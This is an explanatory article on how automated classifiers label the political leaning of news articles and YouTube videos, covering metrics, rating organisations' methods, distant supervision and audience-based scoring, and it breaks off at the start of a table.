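# Automated detection of political leaning in news and video: what the labels measure and what the accuracy means

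## What a political-leaning classifier does

A political-leaning classifier is a program that takes in a text, such as a news article or the title of an online video, and places it on a political scale, usually as left, center or right. People can do this by hand, but the expense grows quickly with the amount of material. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) gives this as the reason for automating the work.

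Several groups have a use for the labels. News aggregators such as AllSides and Ground News show readers coverage from both sides of a story, and Volf and Simko suggest that a classifier could help aggregators find stories that only one side covers. Media researchers Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) built a tool, described in *Media Bias Detector*, that labels the daily articles of ten large US publishers and totals the labels for each. Auditors of online platforms examine the leaning of what a recommendation system offers its users, as *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) did for YouTube. Publishers have also begun to label their own pages. In *A letter to readers* (2025), Los Angeles Times executive chairman Soon-Shiong announced AI-generated notes that place opinion pieces in the paper on the political spectrum.

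Most of the research concerns English-language material from the United States, though there is some on German and Telugu news. Volf and Simko searched three public repositories for labelled data and found twelve datasets, all in English and about US politics.

### From an article to a label

Suppose a local newspaper runs a 600-word report on a city council's vote to cap yearly rent increases. The report uses the phrase "working families" three times and "property rights" once. The program has to return one of three labels.

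A program can only calculate with numbers, so the text first has to become a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest designs a person chooses which features of the text to count. With the two phrases as the only features, the report becomes the vector (3, 1). The classifier stores a weight for every pairing of a feature with a class. The weight is positive where the feature counts as evidence for the class and negative where it counts against. If the weights for left are 0.8 and −0.5, those for center 0.2 and 0.2, and those for right −0.6 and 0.9, the report receives these scores:

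- left: 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.9
- center: 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8
- right: −0.6 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three:

P(left) = e^1.9 / (e^1.9 + e^0.8 + e^−0.9) = 0.72

The same calculation gives 0.24 for center and 0.04 for right. The program returns the most probable class, so the label is left.

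Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this method multinomial logistic regression in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (their version also adds a constant to each score). They point out that the full set of probabilities can be useful in later steps. An article with a probability of 0.72 for left gets the same label as one with 0.40 for left, 0.35 for center and 0.25 for right, so anyone who keeps only the labels can't tell the clear case from the doubtful one.

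Newer systems don't use hand-picked features. A language model such as Google's BERT learns its own numerical representation of text from large amounts of writing. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *A Novel BERT-based Classifier to Detect Political Leaning of YouTube Videos*, used a version of BERT that represents each word by 768 numbers, and added layers that calculate a probability for each of six political classes. The last step is the same as in the rent example. With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a researcher can ask for a label without training a classifier. The prompts in *The explanation makes sense* (2026) contain a news article and a request for one of the words left, center or right, and nothing else. This gives the researcher a label but no probabilities.

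A real classifier learns its weights in training, unlike the invented ones in the rent example. The developers supply many texts, each with a ground-truth label, which is the answer they have decided to treat as correct. For each text, the training procedure calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If the rent report is labeled left, the penalty is −ln(0.72), or 0.33. If it is labeled center, the penalty is −ln(0.24), or 1.43. The procedure then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. The procedure does not test whether the ground-truth labels are any good, so a classifier trained on poor labels will learn to reproduce them.

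Developers usually divide their labelled material into training, validation and test sets. The classifier learns its weights from the training set. Developers use the validation set, which Jurafsky and Martin call the development set, to choose among versions of the classifier. They hold back the test set until the end, because a classifier that has memorised its training examples would score well on them without being able to label anything new. AlDahoul and colleagues divided 10,216,502 video titles into 6,538,557 for training, 1,634,642 for validation and 2,043,303 for testing. Their classifier returned the ground-truth label for 75 percent of the test titles. How the items are divided matters a great deal on this task, because articles from one outlet tend to resemble each other.

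### How the scores work

The results of a test can be shown in a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose the test set has 200 articles, whose ground-truth labels are 50 left, 120 center and 30 right.

| Classifier's label | Ground truth: left | Ground truth: center | Ground truth: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 30 | 9 | 1 | 40 |
| Center | 18 | 105 | 17 | 140 |
| Right | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
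| Total | 50 | 120 | 30 | 200 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their share of all items:

accuracy = (30 + 105 + 12) / 200 = 0.735

Precision and recall apply to one class at a time. The classifier labelled 40 articles left and 30 of them deserved it, so precision for left is 30/40, or 0.75. The test set contains 50 left articles and the classifier found 30 of them, so recall for left is 30/50, or 0.60. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower value than an ordinary average does:

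F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Center | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.808 |
| Right | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.480 |

To get a single figure for the whole classifier, researchers average the three F1 scores. Macro-F1 gives each class the same say, and weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its number of ground-truth items:

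macro-F1 = (0.667 + 0.808 + 0.480) / 3 = 0.65

weighted F1 = (50 × 0.667 + 120 × 0.808 + 30 × 0.480) / 200 = 0.72

The same 200 answers therefore yield 0.65, 0.72 or 0.735, depending on the formula. The gap comes from the right-leaning articles, which are few and which the classifier handles badly. A program that labelled every article center would reach an accuracy of 0.60 here and a macro-F1 of only 0.25. (Its precision for left would be zero divided by zero. A standard piece of software for these calculations, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, by default enters a zero in such cases and issues a warning.)

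Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that papers use the name "macro F1" for two different scores. One is the average given above. The other is the harmonic mean of precision averaged over the classes and recall averaged over the classes. In the example, the second score is 0.66 and the first is 0.65, but the two can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz also shows that "micro F1", another score reported in papers, is identical to accuracy when every item has exactly one label.

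All of these scores treat the classes as unordered. Three of the 53 mistakes in the table confuse left with right and the other 50 involve center, but every mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount.

An average score can hide differences between labels. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two language models, used in combination, on 2,923 US news articles that people had labelled individually. The macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, was 0.73. Precision was 0.83 and recall 0.59 for left-leaning articles, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for right-leaning ones. The models were therefore mostly right when they labelled an article left, but they missed about four in ten of the articles that people had called left. They labelled roughly 820 articles left, while people had given that label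 to 1,148.

### What the label belongs to

*We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier research on the leaning of outlets, social media users, articles and single sentences. These leanings can easily differ within one story. The rent report may quote a landlord whose sentence leans right, while the report as a whole favors the cap and the newspaper's coverage over the year is near the center. An audience's leaning is a property of people, so a weather forecast is not conservative just because most of its readers are.

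Researchers often apply a label from one level to another. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), each video takes the political leaning of its channel. Computer scientists call training on such labels distant supervision. AlDahoul and colleagues trained their classifier this way, and they concede that some videos will lean differently from their channel. Wang and colleagues go in the opposite direction, from articles to publishers. Their example is the Wall Street Journal, whose coverage might look neutral overall while leaning Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment. A single label for the newspaper would hide that difference.

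### Leaning, bias, reliability and stance

"Media bias" is a wider and vaguer term than "political leaning", though many papers use the two interchangeably. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a literature review, describes media bias as slanted coverage and notes that it has no single precise definition. The review includes an older scheme that separates gatekeeping bias (which stories get in), coverage bias (how much room they get) and statement bias (what the text says about them). A classifier that receives one article at a time has no access to the stories an editor left out. Wang and colleagues handle this by measuring selection separately, using how much attention each publisher gives a topic. They treat leaning, along with tone, as part of framing, the way a story is told.

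Other research detects loaded wording without identifying which side it favors. *Automated Detection of Media Bias* (Spinde, 2025) presents a collection of 3,700 sentences that trained experts labeled for bias at the word and sentence level, and a BERT-based model that reaches a macro-F1 of 0.804 on it. That figure cannot be compared with a score for classifying text as left, center or right, because loaded wording and political leaning can occur separately. An editorial may argue for a rent cap in sober language, and a lurid crime story may have no discernible politics.

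A label of left or right does not measure whether the facts in an article are correct. Ad Fontes Media, a US company that rates news sources, plots bias on the horizontal axis of its chart and reliability on the vertical axis, as it explains in *What the Poynter Critique Misses about the Media Bias Chart*. AllSides, which rates outlets and aggregates their stories, does not rate accuracy. The Los Angeles Times tells readers in *L.A. Times Insights* that its labels are not a judgment of a piece's quality.

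Stance means support for or opposition to a particular policy. Ceron and colleagues had two annotators mark 200 documents as supporting, rejecting or neutral towards eight policy positions, including stronger environmental protection and restrictive migration. The annotators' agreement ranged from 0.89 on the environment to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The researchers then converted stances into leanings, so that a document in favor of a liberal society counted as left and one against it as right. This conversion works only for issues that divide left from right. A text can also take a left-wing position on one issue and a right-wing position on another, and Volf and Simko observe that such a text would need its own class, "mixed".

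### The scale and its center

Volf and Simko acknowledge that a single line from left to right is a simplification, as do Ceron and colleagues, who defend it as a well-established tool for analyzing political text at scale. Political scientists also work with several dimensions, such as one for economic policy and another for authoritarianism. Studies that use a single line divide it into different numbers of categories. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) uses five, from −2 for far left to 2 for far right. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* uses six, because its researchers merged two earlier lists of channels and needed a place between center and right for a group they called "antiwoke".

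In the US material, the left and right ends of the line follow the two main parties. Wang and colleagues define leaning as the degree to which an article aligns with the views and concerns of Republicans or Democrats. Volf and Simko describe their left class as mostly liberal and Democratic and their right class as conservative and Republican. This limits how well the labels apply in other countries. AllSides treats support for universal healthcare as a typically left-wing view, but the same view would hardly separate left from right in Britain, where Conservative governments have run a national health service for decades.

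The middle of the scale is harder to interpret than the ends because studies define it differently. Baly and colleagues use "center" for articles with a centrist political ideology, and state that it does not mean articles without political bias, such as reports on sports or technology. Ceron and colleagues' "neutral" class includes texts with no political content as well as texts with no evident leaning to either side. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) uses a prompt that places every article without ideological bias in the center. A football report would therefore be center in the 2026 study, neutral for Ceron and colleagues, and out of place in Baly and colleagues' dataset. A finding that 40 percent of an outlet's articles are "center" could mean that the outlet prefers moderate politics or that it publishes a lot of sports coverage.

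"Center" has yet another meaning when applied to a whole outlet. According to AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019), a center outlet does not predictably tilt either way, and it may publish slanted articles on both sides. Ad Fontes Media, in *What Does it Mean if a Source has a 'Middle/Balanced' Bias?*, similarly gives its middle rating both to websites with little bias and to websites whose content has a variety of bias ratings. Such a definition makes little sense for a single article, yet one of the prompts in *The explanation makes sense* describes center as publications that show little bias or carry a balance of articles from both sides, then asks for one article's label.

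Volf and Simko try to remove the ambiguity by first asking whether politics is the main topic of the text, a property they call politicalness. Only texts that pass would go on to the leaning classifier. When they ran such a filter over a large news collection already labeled left, center and right, it marked about two thirds of the articles as non-political, and inspection of individual cases confirmed that most of these were. A text can still be about politics without taking a side, as an encyclopedia entry on a parliament is. Ceron and colleagues doubt that even experts can consistently separate political texts from non-political ones. A text that describes a country's tax system may seem purely informational, but a slight change that emphasizes the system's inefficiencies is enough to make it political.

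## Labels from rating organisations and human readers

Most ground-truth labels for political leaning are based on someone's judgment of an outlet. Many come from three US organisations: AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news sources for leaning and factual accuracy. According to MBFC's *Methodology*, a 2026 citation study found that 372 scholarly papers cited the site. The three organisations measure different things, so what a classifier learns depends on whose ratings it is trained on.

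### AllSides

AllSides tries to measure how Americans across the political spectrum perceive an outlet. It gives each outlet, and some individual writers, a score between −6 (farthest left) and +6 (farthest right). Scores from −0.99 to +0.99 count as Center. Scores from 1 to 2.99 on either side of zero count as Lean Left or Lean Right, and scores from 3 to 6 count as Left or Right.

AllSides bases its number mainly on two procedures. One is the Editorial Review, for which it assembles six to nine trained panelists, with equal numbers of self-described left, center and right members. They look through the outlet's homepage, politics section, photos and recent articles, going back as far as six months. Each panelist first forms a private view. The panel then meets, members may persuade each other, and each writes down a number. AllSides averages the numbers within the left, center and right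 groups, then averages the three results. The panel can override the result only if everyone present agrees on a different number.

The panelists have no scoring rubric. AllSides argues that fixed weights would not reflect how readers react. In its example, a bland photo scored 0 and a sensational headline scored 8 would average 4, although most people would judge by the headline.

The other procedure is the Blind Bias Survey, in which members of the public read headlines and articles with the branding removed and rate the outlet on an 11-point scale. AllSides averages the answers within each political group and then across the groups, so that a group doesn't gain influence by having more participants. In December 2024, 761 participants rated five outlets this way, including the Associated Press and Breitbart.

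When both procedures have been run, AllSides generally averages the results. A review keeps its full weight for seven months, then drops to 55 percent at 15 months and 10 percent at 24. Visitors can vote on whether they agree with a rating, and heavy disagreement may prompt a new review, but votes alone do not change the rating. Many outlets start with only one reviewer's assessment, which AllSides marks as low-confidence. This warning is easily lost when the ratings are reused. For example, Baly and colleagues recorded the leaning, topic, outlet, author and date of each article they downloaded from AllSides, but no confidence level.

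In February 2026, AllSides (2026) announced a quicker form of review. Six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and 7 full articles, drawn at random from several days of the outlet's homepage, and the articles count for more than the headlines. The first outlet reviewed this way was The Bulwark, which moved from Lean Right to Left (−3.57), skipping two categories. One review is not enough to tell how much of that shift came from the outlet and how much from the new procedure. Either way, a dataset using AllSides labels copied in November 2025 would classify every Bulwark article as right-leaning, but the same articles would be left-leaning if the labels were copied three months later.

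### Ad Fontes Media

Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles and derives each outlet's score from those ratings. Its *Methodology* describes a staff of more than 30 analysts, each with 35 hours of initial training. Three analysts, one each from the left, center and right, read the same article during a video call. They score it individually, then immediately compare scores, discuss any differences and adjust their scores if they see reason to. The average becomes the article's score. If a large gap remains, a second balanced panel rates the article again.

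Each score is a pair of coordinates such as (40, −12), with reliability first and bias second. Analysts assess bias using defined factors called Political Position, Language and Comparison. Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) bases the categories on the bias axis on the policy positions of current US elected officials. This makes the ratings less dependent on the analysts' own sense of the middle, but the same text could get a different score a decade later if a position once at the edge of a party has become ordinary.

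The outlet's score is a weighted average of its articles' scores. The company keeps the exact formula secret but says that low-quality and highly biased articles count for more and move the outlet's score away from the center. An outlet with ninety mild articles and ten strident ones will therefore score farther from the center than its typical article.

By late 2026 Ad Fontes Media had rated over 94,600 articles and episodes from more than 4,770 sources. That averages roughly 20 items per source, though the most popular outlets have several hundred. Analysts add new items every weekday, so scores change gradually. The public chart uses human ratings only. Business customers can also buy ratings of each day's news that combine human and AI judgments.

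These are true item-level labels, and some researchers have used them. *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) started from 31,446 rated articles by 1,121 publishers. Ad Fontes Media charges for its full data, while AllSides licenses its ratings for research at no cost, which may be one reason AllSides ratings are so common in the training sets.

### Media Bias/Fact Check

Media Bias/Fact Check relies on editorial judgment within a fixed formula. Staff, contractors and volunteers gather evidence on an outlet, reading at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, and the primary editor has the last word. The method doesn't call for reviewers of different politics. The reviewers score four categories from −10 to +10, and the outlet's score is their weighted sum:

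score = 0.35 × economic position + 0.35 × social position + 0.15 × balance of news reports + 0.15 × editorial bias

In MBFC's example, an outlet scores −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0. The weighted sum is −4.25 (MBFC rounds each term first and gets −4.26), which falls in the Left-Center band, between −2 and −4.9. Scores within 1.9 of zero count as Least Biased, Left begins at −5, and Right begins at +5.

Seventy percent of an outlet's MBFC score depends on the economic and social positions it promotes, and only 15 percent on its straight news. Suppose a newspaper scores −7.5 on both positions and on its editorials, but 0 on its news reports because they treat each side fairly. Its total is −6.4, well inside the Left category. An outlet's score may therefore not describe its news reports, which is a reason to follow MBFC's request that researchers apply its data within the "intended source-level scope".

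MBFC introduced the formula in January 2025 for new reviews and re-reviews. Outlets it has not reviewed since then still have ratings from the previous method, and the current method has no set interval for re-reviewing them. MBFC acknowledges that it designed its scale mainly for US politics.

In July 2026, Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* listed 2,153 outlets rated Right and 939 rated Left, with an average score of +1.0 across all ratings. MBFC attributes this imbalance to the sites its users submit and to the growth of right-leaning networks online. Researchers who sample outlets from the list will have the same imbalance in their data.

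### How far the ratings agree

An AllSides score summarises perceptions, an Ad Fontes score summarises the coding of selected articles, and an MBFC score mostly reflects policy positions. Direct comparisons of the three are scarce. In *LLMs Left, right, and center*, Hernandes (2024) notes that all of them place the New York Times on the center-left. But a famous newspaper is an easy case, so this is weak evidence that they agree on the thousands of small sites on their lists.

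In a broader check, Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 4*) compared MBFC's ratings with a list of partisan sites compiled by journalists at BuzzFeed News. Each list contained several hundred publishers, and the two disagreed on only nine. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give the number of publishers that appear on both lists, so the rate of disagreement is unknown. Results are less encouraging in the related field of rating news sites' credibility, where research cited by Hernandes found rank correlations between services ranging from 0.32 to 0.90 (1 would mean an identical ordering).

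Even organisations that agree on where an outlet stands can give it different labels, because they divide their scales differently. The Center band takes up a sixth of AllSides' scale, while Least Biased takes up nearly a fifth of MBFC's. AllSides rates Reuters at −0.8, which is Center, but a rating 0.2 further left would be Lean Left. For datasets with only three classes, someone also has to decide what to do with outlets that have intermediate ratings such as Lean Left. *Overview of the CLEF-2023 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Political Bias* (Da San Martino, Alam and colleagues, 2023) uses MBFC's ratings for a three-class collection of outlets, in which the New York Times is labelled left.

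### Giving an article its outlet's label

Distant supervision gives each article its outlet's rating, so a few hundred ratings can label hundreds of thousands of articles without anyone having to read them. A restaurant column in a left-rated newspaper therefore becomes a left-leaning training example unless the researchers filter such pieces out.

Labelling articles with their publisher's rating saves work. Labelling them individually takes time and expertise and invites dispute, as Baly and colleagues point out, and neural networks need very large numbers of examples. Kiesel and colleagues used ratings of 383 publishers to label 754,000 articles, an average of almost 2,000 per rating.

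Giving each article its outlet's rating assumes that the article shares the outlet's leaning. Yeh (2019), in *Using Publisher Partisanship for Partisan News Detection*, points out that a far-right site such as Breitbart also publishes some pieces with no partisan content, and these get the wrong label. The problem can be worse when an outlet is rated center because it publishes slanted articles on both sides. The center label may then be wrong for every one of those articles.

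### Where the 3.11 percent comes from

Baly and colleagues collected 34,737 articles by 73 outlets from AllSides and found that 1,080 (3.11 percent) had a different label from their outlet. They concluded that the assumption that articles share their outlet's leaning generally holds, with many exceptions. That conclusion follows only if somebody judged the articles separately from the outlets, and AllSides' descriptions of its own work suggest that nobody did.

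Baly and colleagues call the labels article-level and say they come from blind surveys, editorial reviews, third-party analysis, independent reviews and community feedback. AllSides uses these procedures to rate outlets and writers. The articles come from AllSides pages that show left, center and right coverage of the same story side by side. AllSides (2023) explained that the headlines on these pages come "from sources we have rated on the left, center, and right". Its updated guide (AllSides, 2026) again credits its media bias ratings and describes no step at which anyone rates the chosen article. AllSides also used outlet ratings in its *Bing News Bias Analysis, 2025* (2025), where it counted every news article from the Wall Street Journal as Center and deliberately ignored the content.

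Some of the 1,080 exceptions probably arise because AllSides rates some opinion pages and columnists separately from the news section. It rates the New York Times opinion page Left, for example, and a sample page that Baly and colleagues reproduce shows the columnist Marc A. Thiessen where other entries name an outlet. When a conservative columnist writes for a left-rated newspaper, the article's label will differ from the newspaper's, but it still comes from a standing rating and not from a reading of the article. Other exceptions could come from changes to outlets' ratings over the years. Neither Baly and colleagues nor AllSides break down the 1,080, so the share due to each cause is unknown.

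The agreement of about 97 percent is therefore weak evidence for distant supervision. If articles take their outlet's rating by default, the procedure would produce that agreement even if half of the articles seemed to lean another way to readers who didn't know the source.

Later datasets also describe AllSides' labels as ratings of individual articles. *Qbias* (2023) contains 21,747 articles from the roundups and credits four expert annotators with tagging each one, which does not match AllSides' own account. Da San Martino and colleagues released 55,272 articles from AllSides as manually annotated data for a public competition. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) still uses Baly and colleagues' labels as ground truth to test language models. A high score on any of these collections shows that a program can reproduce AllSides' ratings of outlets and writers. Baly and colleagues warn that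 the program may do so by recognising the outlet.

### Outlet labels against hand labels

A proper test needs articles that people have labelled individually. Kiesel and colleagues organised such a test as a competition, SemEval-2019 Task 4. Programs had to classify each article as hyperpartisan or not, where hyperpartisan means taking an extreme left-wing or right-wing standpoint, but they did not have to distinguish left from right.

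The organisers prepared two collections. For the small one, three people rated each article on a five-point scale from no to extreme hyperpartisan content. After removing articles with low agreement or an overall verdict of "not sure", the organisers had 1,273 left. They released 645 for training and kept 628 for testing. The large collection held the 754,000 articles labelled by outlet, of which 4,000 formed a second test set. Both test sets were half hyperpartisan, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5, and neither included articles from publishers in the training material.

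Forty-two teams took part, under the names of fictional journalists. Four of them show the pattern:

| Team | Accuracy on hand-labelled articles | Accuracy on outlet-labelled articles |
|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner | 0.822 (1st) | 0.643 (8th) |
| Sally Smedley | 0.809 (3rd) | 0.625 (11th) |
| Joseph Rouletabille | 0.725 (21st) | 0.680 (2nd) |
| Tintin | 0.656 (27th) | 0.706 (1st) |

The winning team trained only on the 645 hand-labelled articles, having tried to use the large collection and found no way to benefit from it. The runner-up, with an accuracy of 0.820, also trained only on the small collection, and the third-placed team used the large one only to pick out informative phrases. Five teams trained only on the hundreds of thousands of articles labelled by outlet, and their accuracy on the hand-labelled test ranged from 0.578 to 0.729.

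Kiesel and colleagues suspect that the mislabelled articles are the most useful ones for training. A sober report from a hyperpartisan site, or a hyperpartisan article in a mainstream outlet, could help a program distinguish an outlet's style from its politics. Distant supervision mislabels both kinds of article, and more data doesn't help because the same error recurs with each one.

The outlet labels still had some value. The tenth-placed team improved its accuracy on the hand-labelled articles by first learning word representations from the large outlet-labelled collection. Baly and colleagues slightly overstate the result in saying that all the top systems did best when they ignored the outlet-labelled articles.

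The competition is limited evidence because the teams differed in much more than their training labels. Teams that used hand-labelled articles were also training on the same kind of judgment that the test required. The organisers had also removed the articles on which readers disagreed most, which presumably made the test easier.

To address the first problem, Yeh held the features and classifiers constant and changed only the labels. The experiments used the SemEval data and a set of Dutch newspaper articles, one of the few tests outside the United States. Classifiers trained on article labels had F1 scores about 10 percent higher on average than those trained on outlet labels, which had higher recall but more false alarms. The result depended heavily on which publishers were in the dataset.

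### What readers see in single articles

Distant supervision would do little harm if outlets differed sharply in every article. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) measured the differences by paying members of the public to read articles. They began with 803,146 articles published in 2013 by thirteen large US news outlets and two political blogs, Daily Kos on the left and Breitbart on the right. Classifiers identified 14 percent as political, and the researchers sampled 10,502 of these, favoring articles with more readers, for 749 online judges to read.

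Two judges read each article, one with the outlet's name and the other with only the title and text. They rated how positive or negative the article was toward the Democratic Party and, separately, toward the Republican Party, rather than labeling it left or right. The researchers converted each rating to a number between −1 and 1, with negative values for coverage that favored Democrats or hurt Republicans, and averaged the two party scores. A report that is neutral about Democrats and somewhat negative about Republicans scores (0 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.25.

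The resulting order of outlets from left to right matched earlier research, but the outlets were closer together than people generally believe. Except in coverage of political scandals, the major outlets chose similar topics and presented them in a largely nonpartisan way. Where slant appeared, it came mostly from criticising one side more than the other and seldom from openly supporting a party.

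A list can therefore rank outlets correctly from left to right and still supply poor labels for their articles. An outlet may rank to the left of another because of a modest average difference, even though most of its political reports favor neither party. Distant supervision would label all of those reports left.

However, this result depends partly on the question raters were asked. The report on the rent cap could argue for the cap throughout and still score 0, as long as it never praised or blamed a party. A rater looking for left-wing policy views would have called it left. The findings also cover only fifteen outlets in a single year, more than a decade ago.

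Baly and colleagues object that crowd-coding is risky because the public has limited awareness of media bias, and judges who miss slant would make outlets look alike. Budak and colleagues had anticipated this problem and admitted only US workers with good records who passed a test of political knowledge. They also limited each worker to 100 articles. In a trial with several judges per article, agreement was about as high as in earlier studies, even when the researchers excluded articles rated neutral.

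### Disagreement among readers

Human readers disagree about what counts as news or politics, even before they judge whether an article leans left or right. Budak and colleagues had pairs of workers sort 1,005 articles into news and other material, and the pairs agreed on 79 percent. They agreed 77 percent of the time on whether a news article was about US politics.

Agreement on partisanship is also moderate. For the hand-labelled articles in SemEval-2019, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.5, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Content analysts usually ask for at least 0.67. The figure covers only the articles that remained after the organisers removed those with low agreement.

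Some of this disagreement reflects readers' own politics. AllSides warns that liberals may rate an outlet as Center because it matches their views, when Americans on average would put it on the left. It also reports that more than half of the people who vote on one of its ratings often disagree with it, but their average is still close to that rating because some would place the outlet farther left and others farther right.

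In the small Bulwark review, all six trained readers placed the outlet left of center on average, but they differed on how far left. Four of them, including both from the right, chose Left, while one from the left and one from the center chose Lean Left. That difference is enough to change the label on a five-category scale.

Researchers can study such differences only if a dataset records who gave each answer. *MBIC* (2021) includes information about the annotators alongside their judgments of biased wording in 1,700 sentences from around 1,000 US articles. Most datasets keep a single label per item. If three readers all answer 0, the average is the same as if they answer −3, 0 and +3, and a classifier is trained on the label "center" in both cases.

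## Labels inferred from who shares and follows

Researchers can also label an item by who shares it, who follows its publisher or which online communities like it, without anyone reading or watching it. If conservatives share a video much more than liberals do, the video counts as right-leaning.

This inference assumes homophily, meaning that people and communities favor content close to their own politics. Lai, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating the Ideology of Political YouTube Videos* that political scientists make the same assumption when they place legislators on a scale by the bills they support, or donors by the campaigns they fund.

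The resulting label describes the people who like an item and only indirectly describes what the item argues. Lai and colleagues accept this and define a video's ideology as "the ideology of those with affinity for the video".

### Scoring outlets by their audience

The simplest scores of this kind apply to whole websites. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and collected the links that these users shared from 2011 to 2022. Each website's score compares the two parties:

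score = (R − D) / (R + D)

R is the proportion of Republican users who shared the site, and D is the proportion of Democratic users who did. If 2 percent of Republicans and 1 percent of Democrats shared it, the score is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.02 + 0.01), or 0.33. The score ranges from −1, when only Democrats share the site, to +1, when only Republicans do.

The method covers over 129,000 websites, far more than any rating organisation does. Its scores have rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with three earlier sets of audience scores. The correlations are lower with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (0.77), AllSides (0.74) and paid online workers (0.49). Yang and colleagues conclude that audience scores measure something different from ratings of the source itself.

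Among local news sites, a station in Oklahoma City scores 0.30 and a Boston-area site scores −0.39. Oklahoma votes heavily Republican and Massachusetts heavily Democratic, so the scores may reflect where the readers live more than what the sites publish. Yang and colleagues also warn that zero on their scale does not necessarily mean politically neutral.

*A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) describes research that used Facebook data instead of Twitter links. The researchers estimated each outlet's leaning from the political leaning of the users who interacted with it, which they got from Facebook's advertising tool.

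An outlet's audience score, like any outlet-level label, can misrepresent single articles. *Analyzing User Ideologies and Shared News During the 2019 Argentinian Elections* (2023) found that people shared stories from outlets across the political spectrum but chose stories that suited their views. This is a reason to score items individually.

### From Reddit votes to video scores

Lai and colleagues rate the political leaning of individual YouTube videos using Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits. Members post links and vote them up or down, which gives each post a score. The researchers assume that a video popular in a political subreddit generally agrees with that subreddit's politics.

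They began with 424 political subreddits chosen by hand, used an algorithm to find others that linked to many of the same videos, and removed those that looked non-political. This left 819 subreddits with about 1.3 million posts linking to YouTube. They then kept only videos posted in at least three subreddits, and subreddits with at least five videos. This removed about two thirds of the posts and left 74,038 videos and 685 subreddits.

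The matrix has a row for each video and a column for each subreddit. If a post scored x, the entry is ln(x + 1), which keeps a few very popular posts from dominating. The entry is zero if the video never appeared in the subreddit or its post had a negative score.

A technique called correspondence analysis turns the matrix into a scale. Suppose four videos about the rent cap appeared in three subreddits, with these entries (rounded to whole numbers):

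| Video | Left-wing subreddit | General news subreddit | Right-wing subreddit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant activist's speech | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Footage of the council vote | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Interview with a landlord | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Think tank's attack on the cap | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 9 | 24 |

The first step is to calculate what each entry would be if all the subreddits had the same tastes. This is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. For the activist's speech in the left-wing subreddit it is 6 × 7 / 24, or 1.75. The actual entry is 4, a surplus of 2.25. In the right-wing subreddit the same speech has a deficit of 2.25.

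The second step divides each surplus or deficit by the square root of the expected entry. The third step finds the single line on which positions for the videos and subreddits best reproduce the whole pattern. Here the left-wing subreddit lands at −1.39, the general one at 0 and the right-wing one at 1.08. Each video's score is the average of these positions, weighted by the entries in its row:

- activist's speech: (4 × −1.39 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 1.08) / 6 = −0.93
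- council footage: (2 × −1.39 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1.08) / 6 = −0.10
- landlord interview: (1 × −1.39 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 1.08) / 6 = 0.31
- think tank's attack: (0 × −1.39 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 1.08) / 6 = 0.72

The council footage is equally popular everywhere, yet it scores slightly left of zero because zero is this collection's average and the right-wing subreddit's entries add up to more than the left-wing one's.

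The line, or first dimension, is the direction in which the data vary most. The calculation also makes no reference to politics, so the researchers have to inspect the result before they can call it ideology. In the real data, supporters of Bernie Sanders came out on the left, r/the_donald on the right, and general subreddits such as r/news near the center.

The matrix covers only videos that Reddit users posted. To score other videos, Lai and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict the matrix scores from each video's title, channel name, description and tags. They did not use transcripts, which exist for only a minority of videos. They trained the model on 49,970 videos, and its predictions for 9,282 test videos correlated at 0.891 with the matrix scores. The average error was 0.295, about 9 percent of the range.

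The score of 0.891 shows that a video's text is enough to predict its pattern of popularity on Reddit, though some of that success may come from recognising the channel's name. The score does not show whether this pattern matches the politics that people see in the video.

### Checks against human judgment

Lai and colleagues gave people pairs of videos and asked which was more liberal or more conservative. The results for the matrix scores are in *Supplemental Appendix for Estimating the Ideology of Political YouTube Videos* (Lai, Brown and colleagues, 2023):

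| Distance between the two scores | Pairs on which people agreed with the scores |
|---|---|
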